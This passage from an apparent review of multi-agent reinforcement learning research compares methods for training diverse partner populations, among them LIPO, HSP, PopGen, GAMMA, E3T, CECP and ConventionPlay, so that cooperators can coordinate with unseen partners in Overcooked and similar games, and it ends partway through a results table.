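XPM-WM's cooperator had the highest average only because it scored so well with XPM-WM's own partners; it came last with the other two groups. LIPO's cooperator beat CoMeDi's with every group, which is hard to reconcile with the view that sabotage ruins a training population. These cooperators practised with their partners instead of imitating them, so they may have learned to get past the handshakes, as Charakorn and colleagues had hoped. The test partners may also have been saboteurs, in which case that skill would raise the score.

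### Sabotage without a handshake

Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, argue that hiding the partner's identity doesn't remove the incentive for sabotage. Their example is a game with a single move:

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Two pairs that settle on (A, C) and (B, E) each score 1, but they score 0 if they swap partners. If the column player in the first pair switches from C to D, that pair's score drops by only 0.1, but the column player's score with a partner that plays B drops by 1. A cross-play penalty with a weight above 0.1 therefore favours D, even though D scores lower than C whatever the other player does. The players observe nothing before moving, so hiding their identities would not remove this incentive.

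Lauffer and colleagues instead require every partner to be *rational*, meaning that its policy must be a best response to at least one possible partner. This rules out D. Their method gives each partner a training companion, called a manipulator. They train the partner only to score well, mostly with its manipulator, and train the manipulator to behave in ways that make the partner incompatible with the rest of the population. They then discard the manipulators.

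In Cramped Room, Lauffer and colleagues' partners scored 240 in self-play and in cross-play. CoMeDi's partners scored 220 in self-play but only 2 in cross-play, where they stood in front of the plate dispenser. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that this kitchen has very little real diversity. Gessler and colleagues' results support that conclusion, since their independent self-play agents scored almost as well there after changing partners. XPM-WM's partners fell from 10.2 dishes in self-play to 0.4 in cross-play in the same kitchen, so some of their incompatibility is probably sabotage too.

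The cross-play score of 240 probably overstates how compatible the partners are, though. To keep them from failing in unfamiliar situations, the method has them play some training games with one another, which also teaches them to get along. Lauffer and colleagues found a rational partner with which a self-play agent scored only 4.6 in Cramped Room. The partner circled the kitchen anticlockwise while the agent expected it to go clockwise, and each waited for the other to move. Their conventions did clash, though a little practice might resolve this.

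The rationality requirement can also be too weak. In Forced Coordination, which needs both cooks, every policy earns 0 with a cook that never moves, so every policy, including one that sabotages, is formally a best response to that cook. The training method may avoid such cases in practice, but Lauffer and colleagues have no proof that it produces rational partners. The method also takes about three times as long as training for low cross-play without manipulators.

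### Would anyone play that way?

Even without sabotage, low cross-play shows only that two partners clash. Sarkar and colleagues' derivation of their objective makes clear what is missing. They score a population by matching each test partner with the member that does best with it. Adding a new partner π raises this score by at least

p(π) · [J(π, π) − max over j of J(π, πⱼ)],

where p(π) is the probability that a test partner plays like π. The part in brackets is LIPO's objective with λ = 1. Training leaves out p(π) because nobody knows it, yet a partner that nobody resembles adds nothing by this formula, however incompatible it is. Sabotage is the extreme case, but a code that two agents happened to invent may be just as unlikely to turn up again. Cui and colleagues' comparison of separate runs is a partial check on this, since a convention that several runs find independently is less likely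 to be an accident. It still doesn't show that people would use it.

LIPO's objective, like L-BRDiv's, can also pass over the cook who avoids onions. If that cook clashes completely with the existing partners, its score is its self-play return. A copy of the best existing partner, with return R, scores (1 − λ)R. Loo and colleagues used λ = 0.25 in most kitchens, so the cook who avoids onions outscores the copy only if its self-play return is more than three quarters of R.

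## The view that designers or people should say which differences matter

A designer who wants to include a cook who avoids onions in the population has to know that some people would play that way. No formula over actions or returns contains this information, because it depends on people's tastes and habits, which aren't part of the game's rules. Some researchers therefore look for it by listing events that a player might care about, asking a language model how people might play, or fitting a model to recorded games.

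### Paying partners for particular events

The simplest way to get a cook who avoids onions is to take points away from it for touching them. Yu, Gao and colleagues, in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, do this with a method called Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP). They train two cooks together. One receives only the game's own reward, and the other, who will become the training partner, receives a private reward

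R_w = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_mφ_m, with every |wⱼ| ≤ C.

Here φⱼ indicates whether event j happens at this step, wⱼ is the number of points the partner gets for it, and C limits the size of the weights. The events include picking up an onion, putting it in a pot and delivering a soup. The game's own reward is also on the list, with a weight of 0 or 1, so some partners get no reward for serving soup.

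Wang and colleagues produce the candidates for ZSC-Eval's test partners in nearly the same way, but they always keep the game's reward r:

r_w = r + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_mφ_m, with every |wⱼ| ≤ 20 and at most three weights other than zero.

Keeping r is meant to prevent sabotage, and the limit of three to rule out bizarre combinations of tastes. In Overcooked, r is sometimes reduced to a tenth of its value, and any candidate that cannot deliver a single soup when paired with its best response is discarded.

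Suppose a partner has r at full value and a weight of −20 on picking up a dish, so it loses 20 points each time it picks one up. A soup earns 20 points, so the partner gains nothing overall if it fetches the dish itself, but gains 20 if its colleague does. It should learn not to pick up dishes, and a cooperator that trains with it has to learn to bring them.

In theory, private rewards can produce any partner that doesn't adapt to its colleague. Yu and colleagues prove this by starting with the behaviour they want, finding a best response to it, and then choosing rewards that make the behaviour optimal alongside that response. But the proof allows a separate reward for every action in every situation, while a list of a dozen or so events does not. Neither list has an event for walking clockwise, for example, so no choice of weights directly rewards a cook for going round Coordination Ring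 in that direction.

Yu and colleagues drew each weight at random from two or three values, which gave 216 possible combinations in the standard kitchens. Many combinations led to the same behaviour, so the researchers trained 36 partners and selected 18 one at a time, each time choosing the partner that most increased the total difference in event counts. They combined these with 18 partners from MEP. When they skipped the selection and kept all 36, the cooperator did worse in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, although it had more partners to learn from. The partners' varied preferences also made the cooperator harder to train. With only 50 or 100 games running in parallel, training was unstable and failed in three of five kitchens, so they ran 300.

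### What an event list can miss

The best result for private rewards comes from Distant Tomato, a kitchen where tomato soup earns as much as onion soup but takes more walking. Yu and colleagues paired their cooperator with a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in the pots. The pair scored 278, while cooperators trained with Fictitious Co-Play, MEP and TrajeDi scored between 16 and 23.

Much of the credit for HSP's advantage in that kitchen belongs to the designers who wrote the list. The weight for picking up a tomato could be 0, 10 or 20, while the weight for picking up an onion could be −5, 0 or 5, so the designers had biased the partners towards tomatoes before training began. HSP had much less of an advantage in kitchens that stock only onions. When paired with models of human play, it led by about 9 to 13 points in Asymmetric Advantages and did no better than MEP in Coordination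 Ring or Counter Circuit. Yu and colleagues attribute this partly to the models, whose games covered only a narrow part of the range in the human recordings they were meant to imitate.

Their study with 60 volunteers gives better evidence that the preferences are real. Some people in Distant Tomato did favour tomatoes. HSP's cooperator correctly added a tomato to a half-filled pot of tomatoes 1.4 times per game, which the other three cooperators never did. When people chose onions, it scored about the same as the others. In Many Orders, a kitchen with three pots and three recipes, teams with HSP's cooperator scored 383, against 317 to 324 for the rest, largely because it used the middle pot. It had no clear advantage in Asymmetric Advantages or Coordination Ring. With about a dozen people per kitchen, the exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain, but it makes sense that knowing people's preferences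 helps in kitchens that offer choices they can have preferences about.

Wang and colleagues accept that event lists need careful work by hand and are hard to make complete. HSP ranked first in 48% of the comparisons in their benchmark, more often than any other method. However, the test partners came from the same kind of event rewards as HSP's training partners, which weakens this evidence because a preference missing from both lists would not have lowered HSP's score.

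### Asking a language model how people might play

Teiletche and colleagues leave the list-making to a language model. Their system, PopGen, first gives the model a description of the game and asks for ways of playing it, such as "onion-to-pot master". To measure how varied the answers are, they convert each description into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. If e_k is the embedding of description k, scaled to length 1, the diversity of K descriptions is

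D = 2/(K(K − 1)) · Σ √(2(1 − e_k · e_l)), summed over all pairs k < l.

The square root is the ordinary distance between the two embeddings, which is 0 for identical embeddings and 1.41 for embeddings at right angles. Like expected action variation, D is an average over pairs, so it can be high even when the population contains duplicates.

A high D is easy to get by writing nonsense. Teiletche and colleagues therefore also have a language model grade each description from 0 to 5 on realism, relevance to the game and how specific it is, for a total out of 15. PopGen asks for about twice as many descriptions as it needs, each with an estimate of its probability, which encourages the model to include less obvious answers. A second request then merges them into the best set. For sets of 30 descriptions, averaged over four games, the results were:

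| How the model was prompted | Diversity | Quality (out of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| One separate request per description | 0.446 | 14.45 |
| Several at a time, with probabilities | 0.726 | 12.03 |
| PopGen: the same, then merging | 0.728 | 12.74 |

The merging step recovered some quality without losing diversity, but separate requests still gave clearly better descriptions. Asking for four times as many candidates, rather than twice as many, reduced diversity, probably because the model could then drop more of the unusual ones.

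The realism grade matters most for the argument because it is used in place of the missing knowledge of how likely people are to play a certain way. Under the grading instructions, a style gets 3 points if even 0.01% of players might adopt it. No person checked the grades, so they are one language model's estimates of what people do.

### Turning a description into a partner

*LLM-Assisted Semantically Diverse Teammate Generation for Efficient Multi-agent Coordination* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to translate each text description of a partner into a reward function, then trains a partner on it for the cooperator to practise with. This method, SemDiv, automates the event list. It keeps a partner only after checking that the partner's behaviour is meaningful, new and true to the description. The agents learn a specialised policy for each kind of partner and use a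 language model to work out which policy fits an unfamiliar one. Li and colleagues report that SemDiv found behaviours that other methods never reached.

PopGen's language model writes the partner directly, without using a reward, as a short Python program that chooses an action in each situation. The program then plays several games, and a model that can read images and game records judges whether each game matches the description. If too few games match, another model diagnoses the problem and the language model rewrites the program, up to five times.

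Teiletche and colleagues compared programs with partners trained on generated rewards, using the same descriptions for both. In games with starting positions not used during the rewriting, the programs matched their descriptions 66% of the time and the trained partners 43%. The gap was widest in Level-Based Foraging (61% against 13%) and small in a hunting game (74% against 71%). Writing a program took 8 seconds, while training a partner took 48 minutes. An agent can earn a reward without behaving as described, whereas a program specifies the behaviour directly.

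Even so, about a third of the programs' games did not match. The true share may be higher, because the judge's instructions allowed it to count a reasonable attempt as a match even if the situation prevented success, and the same language model both wrote the programs and judged them.

### How PopGen's cooperators did

Teiletche and colleagues trained each cooperator with four PopGen partners and tested it with four scripted partners per game. The rival methods also used four training partners, except Fictitious Co-Play, which used twelve, counting earlier copies. In the hunting game, two agents can catch rabbits alone for 0.5 points or stags together for 2. In the game with four landmarks, a successful meeting also earns 2. The table gives the average score across the test partners and the score with the partner each cooperator did worst with.

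| Game | Average, PopGen | Average, best rival | Worst partner, PopGen | Worst partner, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four landmarks | 1.70 | 1.56 (CoMeDi) | 1.41 | 1.40 (CoMeDi) |
| Level-Based Foraging | 0.87 | 0.81 (self-play) | 0.76 | 0.73 (Fictitious Co-Play) |
| Hunting | 1.59 | 1.30 (MEP) | 1.33 | 1.07 (Fictitious Co-Play) |
| Overcooked | 121 | 86 (CoMeDi) | 31.2 | 11.2 (CoMeDi) |

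PopGen came first in every column. In Overcooked, the cooperators adjusted to their partners. With a partner that filled and started the pots, they fetched 10.6 dishes per game and served 8.1 soups. With a partner that only fetched dishes and served soups, they put 5.2 onions in the pots and fetched almost no dishes.

PopGen's lead is most solid in the hunting game. In Overcooked, its worst-partner score averaged 31.2, compared with 0.5 for CoMeDi and 0 in every self-play run, but the standard deviation over PopGen's five runs was 44.6. Since scores can't be negative, at least three of those runs must have scored below 25, and one or two good populations produced most of the advantage. PopGen's average score across the four partners also depends heavily on one of them, the partner that fills and starts the pots, which contributes 85 of the 121 points. With the two partners that wait for someone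 else to cook, CoMeDi scored 141 and 112, while PopGen scored 53 with each.

The choice of test partners also favours PopGen. Teiletche and colleagues wrote the partners without a language model and never showed them to one, so nothing leaked from the test into training. But they chose partners with "semantically distinct" behaviours, such as only filling pots or only hunting stags, which are the differences PopGen's descriptions express. A test with partners who all shared the work but walked round the kitchen in different directions might have given a different result. PopGen's partners and the test partners are also all programs, whether written by hand or by machine, which may partly explain why cooperators trained with programs beat those trained with reward-driven partners in all four games.

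### Different words, same play

The distance between two texts can be a poor guide to how differently the partners they describe will play. "Always go to landmark A" and "always go to landmark B" are almost the same sentence, yet the two partners need opposite responses. "A tireless porter who keeps the pot full" and "an onion lover who cooks nothing else" have few words in common, yet both partners may just carry onions. The landmark game is the one game where PopGen barely differs from CoMeDi, which one would expect if words add little when the options differ only in name.

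Language models may also favour some kinds of difference over others. Hayler and colleagues found that models playing cooperative games rely heavily on the meaning of the names and descriptions in a game. When those meanings suggested one strategy and the game's structure suggested another, most models switched between the two and coordinated badly. A model that relies on meaning in this way could well describe many colourful characters but omit a mundane, important difference, such as who gives way in a corridor.

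The checking step in PopGen doesn't catch this because it compares each partner with its own description, not with the other partners. A designer could add a test from the earlier views, such as measuring whether the partners' best responses differ, and drop any duplicates.

Another option is to study how people differ, then use a language model to generate agents that differ in similar ways. *Algorithmic Prompt Generation for Diverse Human-like Teaming and Communication* (2025) reports a study in which people played Steakhouse, a cooking game inspired by Overcooked, and teams differed in how they divided the workload, among other things. The paper then uses a procedure called PLAN-QD to search for prompts that make language-model agents vary in such ways. The kinds of difference therefore come from observing people, but a designer still has to decide which ones to measure.

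### Learning partners from recorded games

One can also avoid naming the differences altogether. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, train a *generative model*, which learns to produce new partners resembling the players in a set of recorded games. The recordings may come from people or from a simulated population. Their method, GAMMA, has two networks. An encoder reads a whole game and compresses one player's style into a short list of numbers, z. A decoder takes z and the game so far and predicts that player's next action. Training maximises

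E[ Σₜ log p(aₜ | z, game so far) ] − β · KL( q(z | whole game) ‖ N(0, I) ).

The first term rewards accurate predictions. In the second, q is the encoder's distribution over z, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence penalises it for differing from a standard bell curve, with β setting the strength of the penalty. The published formula adds this term, which would reward the difference, so the sign is presumably a misprint. Because the penalty keeps the styles close to the bell curve, a z drawn at random from it should give a plausible player. The cooperator trains with a partner that has a newly drawn z in every game.

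An ordinary imitation model tends to blend the players it learns from. If half of them go to landmark A and half to B, a model without z has to give both choices the same probability at the start. GAMMA can store the choice in z and produce a partner that is committed to one landmark from the first step.

Liang and colleagues found that GAMMA did better in games with real people than the methods it built on, whether its recordings came from people or from populations made with Fictitious Co-Play, MEP or CoMeDi. Human recordings were also more useful than earlier papers had suggested, particularly in a new, more complex kitchen.

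The generated partners may not be new in a way that matters. Liang and colleagues argue that the model combines and interpolates between the players it has seen, and their plot shows its partners spread over a much larger area than the eight agents it learned from. But the plot shows distances between values of z, which training pushes to fill the space evenly. A point halfway between "go to A" and "go to B" might represent a partner that picks either one, or one that walks to the empty ground between them.

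Human recordings are also scarce, because reinforcement learning needs far more games than people will play and each new kitchen needs new recordings. Liang and colleagues use the encoder to find which values of z a small number of human games produce, then draw most training partners from that region. This makes the partners more typical of people without discarding what the model learned from simulated play. The method still selects only from partners the model can produce, so if neither the simulated population nor the recordings include a cook who avoids onions, the cooperator will probably never train with one.

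## The view that diversity is the wrong target

Researchers train diverse partners to produce a good cooperator, but nobody has shown that maximising a diversity measure reliably does this. Rahman and colleagues made this criticism when they introduced minimum coverage sets, calling the existing measures heuristic and "not well-justified". Some researchers therefore optimise something else, such as how much the cooperator can still learn from a partner or how well it identifies its partner. Their methods usually still need some diversity, as most of their papers acknowledge.

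### Specialists

In a kitchen with several recipes, a population can score well on diversity because every pair in it cooks everything. Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2024), in *Diversity Is Not All You Need*, argue that a cooperator also needs partners that each stick to one thing. If X is the recipe that a pair completes in a game, their definitions for n pairs are

diversity = H(X),

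specialisation = −(1/n) · Σᵢ H(X | pair i),

where H(X) is the entropy of the recipes across the whole population and H(X | pair i) is the entropy for one pair. With four pairs and four recipes, for example:

| Population | Diversity | Specialisation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pair always cooks its own recipe | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Every pair picks a recipe at random | 1.39 | −1.39 | 0 |
| All pairs always cook the same recipe | 0 | 0 | 0 |

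A pair that will cook any dish may go along with whatever the cooperator starts, so the cooperator can make its own preferred dish every time without having to find out its partner's preference.

The sum in the last column is the mutual information between pair and recipe, the concept on which *Diversity Is Not All You Need* bases its measures. It is also the Jensen–Shannon divergence from earlier, applied to recipes instead of actions. The objection therefore counts against MEP's entropy bonus, but not against measures that already subtract individual randomness.

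Charakorn and colleagues add a third quantity, *overfitness*, which is one minus a population's average success rate with an "oracle generalist", a reference agent meant to work with any reasonable partner. A partner that requires a handshake can be a perfect specialist and still fail with the oracle generalist. Training for low cross-play, as LIPO does, produced partners that were diverse and specialised but overfit. Adding mixed play reduced the overfitting but risked losing the specialisation. Cooperators were less robust if their partners were overfit or unspecialised.

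Their remedy, SpecTRL, trains new agents to earn reward alongside the original partners. A new agent has to get its original partner to cooperate, so it learns that partner's recipe. Sabotage earns no reward, so training doesn't encourage the new agent to learn it. In a second version, the new agents also imitate the original partners' actions, which kept the population diverse. Charakorn and colleagues found that the new populations trained more robust cooperators than the original populations did.

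The experiments used a kitchen in which the recipe is the obvious convention. But the definitions allow any feature of a game to serve as the convention, so a designer who chose the route would count ten agents, each with its own route to landmark A, as ten perfect specialists. Despite its title, the paper keeps diversity as a goal, calling specialisation crucial "in addition to diversity".

### Partners worth practising with

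A partner's usefulness also depends on what the cooperator can already do. Once the cooperator can follow any partner to landmark A, another partner that goes there adds nothing, however unusual its route. A designer can detect this redundancy from the cooperator's results, without comparing partners.

The simplest rule is to practise with partners that give a low return. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) applies this rule to combinations of kitchen and partner, drawing the partners from past versions of the cooperator. It reports better results than with the usual alternative, but also reports that the rule can pick combinations too hard to learn from.

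That alternative is *regret*, the return that the cooperator c is missing with a partner π:

regret = J(BR(π), π) − J(c, π).

Wang and colleagues use regret in ROTATE to decide which partners to generate next. A third criterion is *learnability*, which is high when the cooperator is neither sure to fail nor sure to succeed. If a game can only be won or lost, a simple score is p(1 − p), where p is the cooperator's present chance of winning. In the landmark game the criteria can disagree completely:

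| Partner | Best response wins | Cooperator wins now | Failure rate | Regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never moves | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Goes to A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Goes to B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Goes to B only after a secret signal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Choosing partners by failure rate wastes practice on the partner that never moves. Choosing by regret avoids this, but it requires a best response for every partner and gives the highest score to the partner with the secret signal. A method that searches for high regret therefore needs separate protection against such handshakes. Choosing by learnability requires no best response and favours the partner going to B, which the cooperator has half mastered. But it would also skip a partner with an unusual, legitimate convention that the cooperator has never yet got right.

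*Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork* selects partners by learnability. The method, UPD, generates them during training, so it needs no population prepared beforehand. The paper reports strong results in Level-Based Foraging and Overcooked.

Both methods give up the fixed population but still train with varied partners. As the cooperator masters one kind of partner, its regret and learnability with that kind both fall, and training moves on to another. According to the UPD paper, the method's mechanism "enables effective partner diversity", and Wang and colleagues want diverse partners too. They report that ROTATE significantly outperformed its rivals with unseen partners in Overcooked and Level-Based Foraging, although Fictitious Co-Play did as well as ROTATE in *JaxAHT*'s later comparison. A selection rule also can't choose a partner that was never generated, such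 as the cook who avoids onions.

### A noisy copy of the cooperator

Yan, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *An Efficient End-to-End Training Approach for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, do without a population in a simpler way. They start from MEP's objective, which combines a reward for playing well with one's own copy and a bonus for entropy. A policy that pursues only the first is an ordinary self-play agent. One that pursues only the second chooses every action with equal probability. Their method, E3T, simply mixes the two:

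partner = ε · (random policy) + (1 − ε) · (copy of the cooperator).

With ε = 0.5, the partner moves randomly half the time and otherwise does what the cooperator would do in its place. This weakens the case for MEP, because its larger bonuses probably produced largely random partners in Counter Circuit, and random actions require no training.

E3T also predicts the partner's next action from the partner's last five steps and gives this prediction to the cooperator. The copy that acts as partner gets a random prediction instead, so it can't adjust to the cooperator's next action. Yan and colleagues note that some people ignore their AI partner in much the same way.

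They compared training times in Cramped Room, and tested the cooperators in all five standard kitchens with models of human play:

| Method | Hours of training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.5 | 65.8 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 7.6 | 71.7 |
| MEP | 17.9 | 89.7 |
| E3T | 1.9 | 114.1 |

E3T scored 27% more than MEP in about a tenth of the time, and it also did better in a study with 20 people. The argument depends on these experiments because the accompanying guarantee is very weak. A best response to the noisy partner is guaranteed to lose at most 4εr/(1 − γ)² when it plays with the copy without noise, where r is the largest reward per step. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.5, this bound is 200 times the largest possible return.

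Noise probably helps because random moves leave plates and cooks in odd places, which gives the cooperator the kind of practice that Gessler and colleagues found useful. In a three-player football game, self-play teams scored in 79% of attempts, but in only 7% after Yan and colleagues mixed players from different runs. With noisy partners, teams scored in 76% of attempts before mixing and 49% after, though each method had only three runs and the 49% figure is quite uncertain.

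In Forced Coordination, which needs both cooks, Yan and colleagues set ε to 0. A partner that moves at random gives the cooperator little reason to cooperate in that kitchen. With ε at 0, E3T's advantage over self-play came from predicting the partner's actions. In Coordination Ring, scores rose and then fell as ε increased, peaking at 0.3 with trained partners and 0.5 with the model of human play. The designer therefore has to tune ε to the kitchen and the expected partner.

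Adding noise to a copy of the cooperator doesn't give the copy new plans. If the cooperator goes to landmark A, its copy will also go to A, with detours. A random step may occasionally take the copy towards B, but the cooperator never meets a partner that keeps choosing B. Yan and colleagues write that "partner diversity is essential for zero-shot coordination", and that more variety in actions alone is not enough. They regard E3T as an efficient way to get diversity. That is true if diversity means entropy, but a population of one has no diversity by any measure of how much partners differ from one another.

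### Many kitchens instead of many partners

*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) trains an agent in self-play, with a single partner, on a large variety of automatically generated tasks. The method, Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), relies on this variety to make some habits useless. Leaving onions on one particular counter, for example, doesn't help if the counter is somewhere else in the next game. Changing the kitchen also puts both cooks into unfamiliar situations, much as E3T's noise does.

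Of the proposals so far, this comes closest to giving up diverse partners, but Zhang and colleagues found a limit to it in a version of the landmark game. Two agents had to reach the same one of two goals and stay there, and the goals moved from game to game. Self-play and Fictitious Co-Play agents trained with fixed goals failed when the goals were somewhere new. CEC's agents found the new goals but scored lower with unfamiliar partners. This makes sense because a rule such as "go to the goal further north" works almost wherever the goals are, but is just as arbitrary as "go to A".

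Zhang and colleagues therefore combine the two kinds of variety in a method called CECP. It works like Fictitious Co-Play, except that the six partners and the cooperator each train across many generated kitchens. When both the partners and the goal positions were new, CEC scored about half as much as CECP.

In Overcooked, CECP had the highest average cross-play score in the five standard kitchens, although it had not trained in them and most of its rivals had. It also beat CEC in 100 generated kitchens, where agents trained in a single kitchen failed. CECP's partners were not especially varied, with an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.299, compared with 0.309 for Fictitious Co-Play, 0.336 for MEP and 0.429 for CoMeDi. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of diversity, since CECP also differs from all three in its training kitchens.

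CECP also has to predict the next state of the game, which requires it to anticipate its partner. Cross-play scores fell clearly when Zhang and colleagues removed this prediction task. The task may explain why CECP can combine varied partners with varied kitchens, since the same combination gave poor results with standard networks in the earlier CEC work.

How new the test kitchens were is open to dispute. Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2024) object in *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* that CEC trained on variations of known test layouts. Zhang and colleagues kept the five original layouts out of training, but their generator, taken from CEC, makes new kitchens by moving the onions, pots and serving counters and rotating the layout. Both statements can be true, in which case the agents had trained in kitchens that closely resembled the test kitchens.

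Ruhdorfer and colleagues' benchmark generates training kitchens without reference to the test kitchens, and current methods mostly failed on it. The only combination that generalised even partly was PAIRED, in which a second learning system designs the kitchens, with a network of several specialised parts. Some generated kitchens were impossible to solve even late in training. Ruhdorfer and colleagues also thought partner populations infeasible in this setting, because the computation required grows with the number of partners for each kitchen. CECP avoids a separate population for every kitchen by training each partner in all of them, but each agent still needs 3 billion steps.

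Zhang and colleagues conclude that varied kitchens alone do not stop self-play agents from forming conventions, and they do not present them as a substitute for varied partners. They expect CECP to improve further with more diversity in both kitchens and partners.

### Working out who the partner is

A single cooperator may fail to use what it could learn from a population, even a good one. Ni and colleagues show this with a two-player signalling game. In each of 16 rounds, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four signals. Bob can guess the number, for 1 point if right and −1 if wrong, or stay out for 0. He then learns the true number. Alice may use any of the 24 one-to-one codes between numbers and signals.

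Without knowing the code in advance, Bob can get about 13 of the 16 points by staying out the first time he sees each of three signals and working out the fourth by elimination. But when Ni and colleagues trained a single Bob with a growing population of Alices, he settled on a compromise that did not adapt well.

Their method, TBS, trains several specialists instead. It first measures how similar two training pairs A and B are by their cross-play return as a share of their self-play return:

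s(A, B) = [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)] / [J(A₁, A₂) + J(B₁, B₂)].

Two pairs that walk to landmark A by different routes score 1, while a pair that goes to A and a pair that goes to B score 0. A clustering algorithm sorts the pairs into groups, and TBS trains one best response for each group. During a game, TBS predicts the partner's intentions, such as picking up an onion, with one model per group and a general model trained on all the groups. It plays the best response for the group whose model's predictions are closest to the general model's. At the start of the game it hasn't yet observed the partner, so it picks a best response at random.

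TBS matched or beat a single best response in six of seven kitchens when the cooks could see everything, and in all seven when they could not. As the population in Counter Circuit grew from 5 to 75 agents, TBS improved more than the single best response, although the latter also improved, which it had not done in the signalling game. The held-out partners were trained in the same kind of way as the population, with randomly altered rewards, so most of them probably resembled one of the groups. A partner unlike any group would get the least unsuitable specialist.

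Ni and colleagues state that the method needs a varied population, and they call a diverse set of partners one of the most important factors for this kind of cooperation.

A cooperator that identifies its partner's strategy must also be able to revise that identification. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) tests a method called TALENTS by replacing the partner halfway through a game with one that follows a different strategy. A version with fixed beliefs kept its first estimate of the partner, and its reward dropped in the second half.

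Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, use no training population. They describe a partner by a list of yes-or-no capabilities. For instance, a person who leaves a bulky object for the robot to carry may be unable to lift it, or may choose not to. After each task, their method samples possible lists and simulates how the pair would have acted under each. It gives more weight to the lists that reproduce what happened and uses them to plan the next task, even if that task is different.

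The original method simulated a single plan for each list, but people often acted differently. In tests on 225 Overcooked games played by 15 people, its estimates improved substantially when it compared each list with a diverse set of plans. The revised method therefore uses diversity in its simulations, though not in training, and Tisnikar and colleagues call accounting for diversity "essential for robust human-AI teaming".

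### Partners that can be led

A cooperator that adapts to every partner can still score less than it could. Suppose two players choose between landmarks 20 times, and meeting at A scores 1 point while meeting at B scores 0.6. The partner starts by going to B. If the cooperator follows it every time, the total is 12. If the cooperator instead goes to A the first two times, it loses the 1.2 points it would have scored by following. A partner that can adapt will then switch to A, for a total of 18. If the partner is stubborn, the cooperator has to return to B, and the total is 10.8. Testing the partner is worthwhile if more than one partner in six can adapt. But if all the partners in training are stubborn, the cooperator learns to always follow.

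The usual two-stage recipe has this effect because each frozen partner from self-play tends to know only one convention. *Beyond Partner Diversity* also aims to train cooperators that steer their teams, and adds an objective for this. It still draws frozen partners from a pool with equal probability.

Sriraman and colleagues change the partners instead. ConventionPlay starts with an ordinary population and sorts it into conventions by cross-play returns, much as TBS does. It then trains a second set of partners, each of which can adapt to some but not all of the conventions. The final cooperator trains with both sets, so it has to find out what each partner can do.

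The table gives scores, as percentages of a reference value, in games where each convention yields a different reward. The adaptive partners could follow several conventions. SyKLRBR, one of the competing methods, trains agents in levels, with each level learning to respond to those below it.

| Game | Fixed partners, ConventionPlay | Fixed partners, best rival | Adaptive partners, ConventionPlay | Adaptive partners, best rival |
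|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated matrix game | 36.6 | 37.4 (Fictitious Co-Play) | 52.6 | 48.1 (CoMeDi) |
| Six landmarks | 60.6 | 56.5 (Fictitious Co-Play) | 66.1 | 53.7 (Fictitious Co-Play) |
| Building an object with tools | 44.7 | 44.3 (SyKLRBR) | 53.7 | 14.5 (Fictitious Co-Play) |

In the matrix game, ConventionPlay tried other options for 3 to 6 rounds with a partner that never changed its choice, while most rivals adopted the partner's choice after 1 to 3. Sriraman and colleagues report that this reduced performance with fixed partners by 0 to 5%. The loss was larger in one version of the tool game, where only some conventions gave higher rewards than others and ConventionPlay scored 74.3, compared with 81.3 for the best rival.

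The large gap in the last row has another cause. Two agents that have only learned to follow may each wait for the other to commit, and then nothing gets built. Sriraman and colleagues used the same sampling procedure to make the training partners and the adaptive test partners in this table, which favours their method, but they report the same pattern with hand-programmed adaptive partners.

ConventionPlay relies on other methods to find conventions, and Sriraman and colleagues describe it as compatible with any way of generating diversity. It adds diversity in how many conventions each partner can follow, which the earlier measures largely overlook. It builds every adaptive partner from conventions already in the original population, so it can't supply any that the population lacks.

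## Whether a more diverse population trains a better cooperator

Comparing training methods only loosely tests whether diversity helps, because methods that produce more varied partners usually also produce partners of different skill, and some give the cooperator more practice. A few experiments test the question more directly, but their results conflict, partly because they vary different things that are all called diversity.

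### The widest spread and the worst cooperator

Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind, and Zero-Shot Coordination*, set out to build an unusually varied population for Overcooked. They used a quality-diversity search, an evolutionary method for finding many good solutions that differ in chosen respects. They sorted pairs of cooks by the number of onions fetched, dishes fetched and ingredients put in the pot. Each count had ten levels, giving 1,000 combinations, and the search kept the highest-scoring pair it found for each combination. It tried 25,000 candidates, made by altering the networks of existing pairs or by swapping cooks between pairs.

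They compared the result with four populations of 36 partners that Wang and colleagues had published with their benchmark. They used the same algorithm to train cooperators on each population, then tested the cooperators in six kitchens with the benchmark's held-out partners.

| Training population | Spread of skill | Spread of subtasks | Drop after a partner swap | Score with new partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
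| Quality-diversity search | 4.77 | 10.34 | −8.55 | 0.24 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 16.36 | 7.46 | 11.84 | 0.38 |
| TrajeDi | 16.24 | 7.24 | 6.59 | 0.46 |
| MEP | 16.97 | 6.65 | 9.82 | 0.47 |
| HSP | 14.32 | 8.61 | 32.81 | 0.51 |

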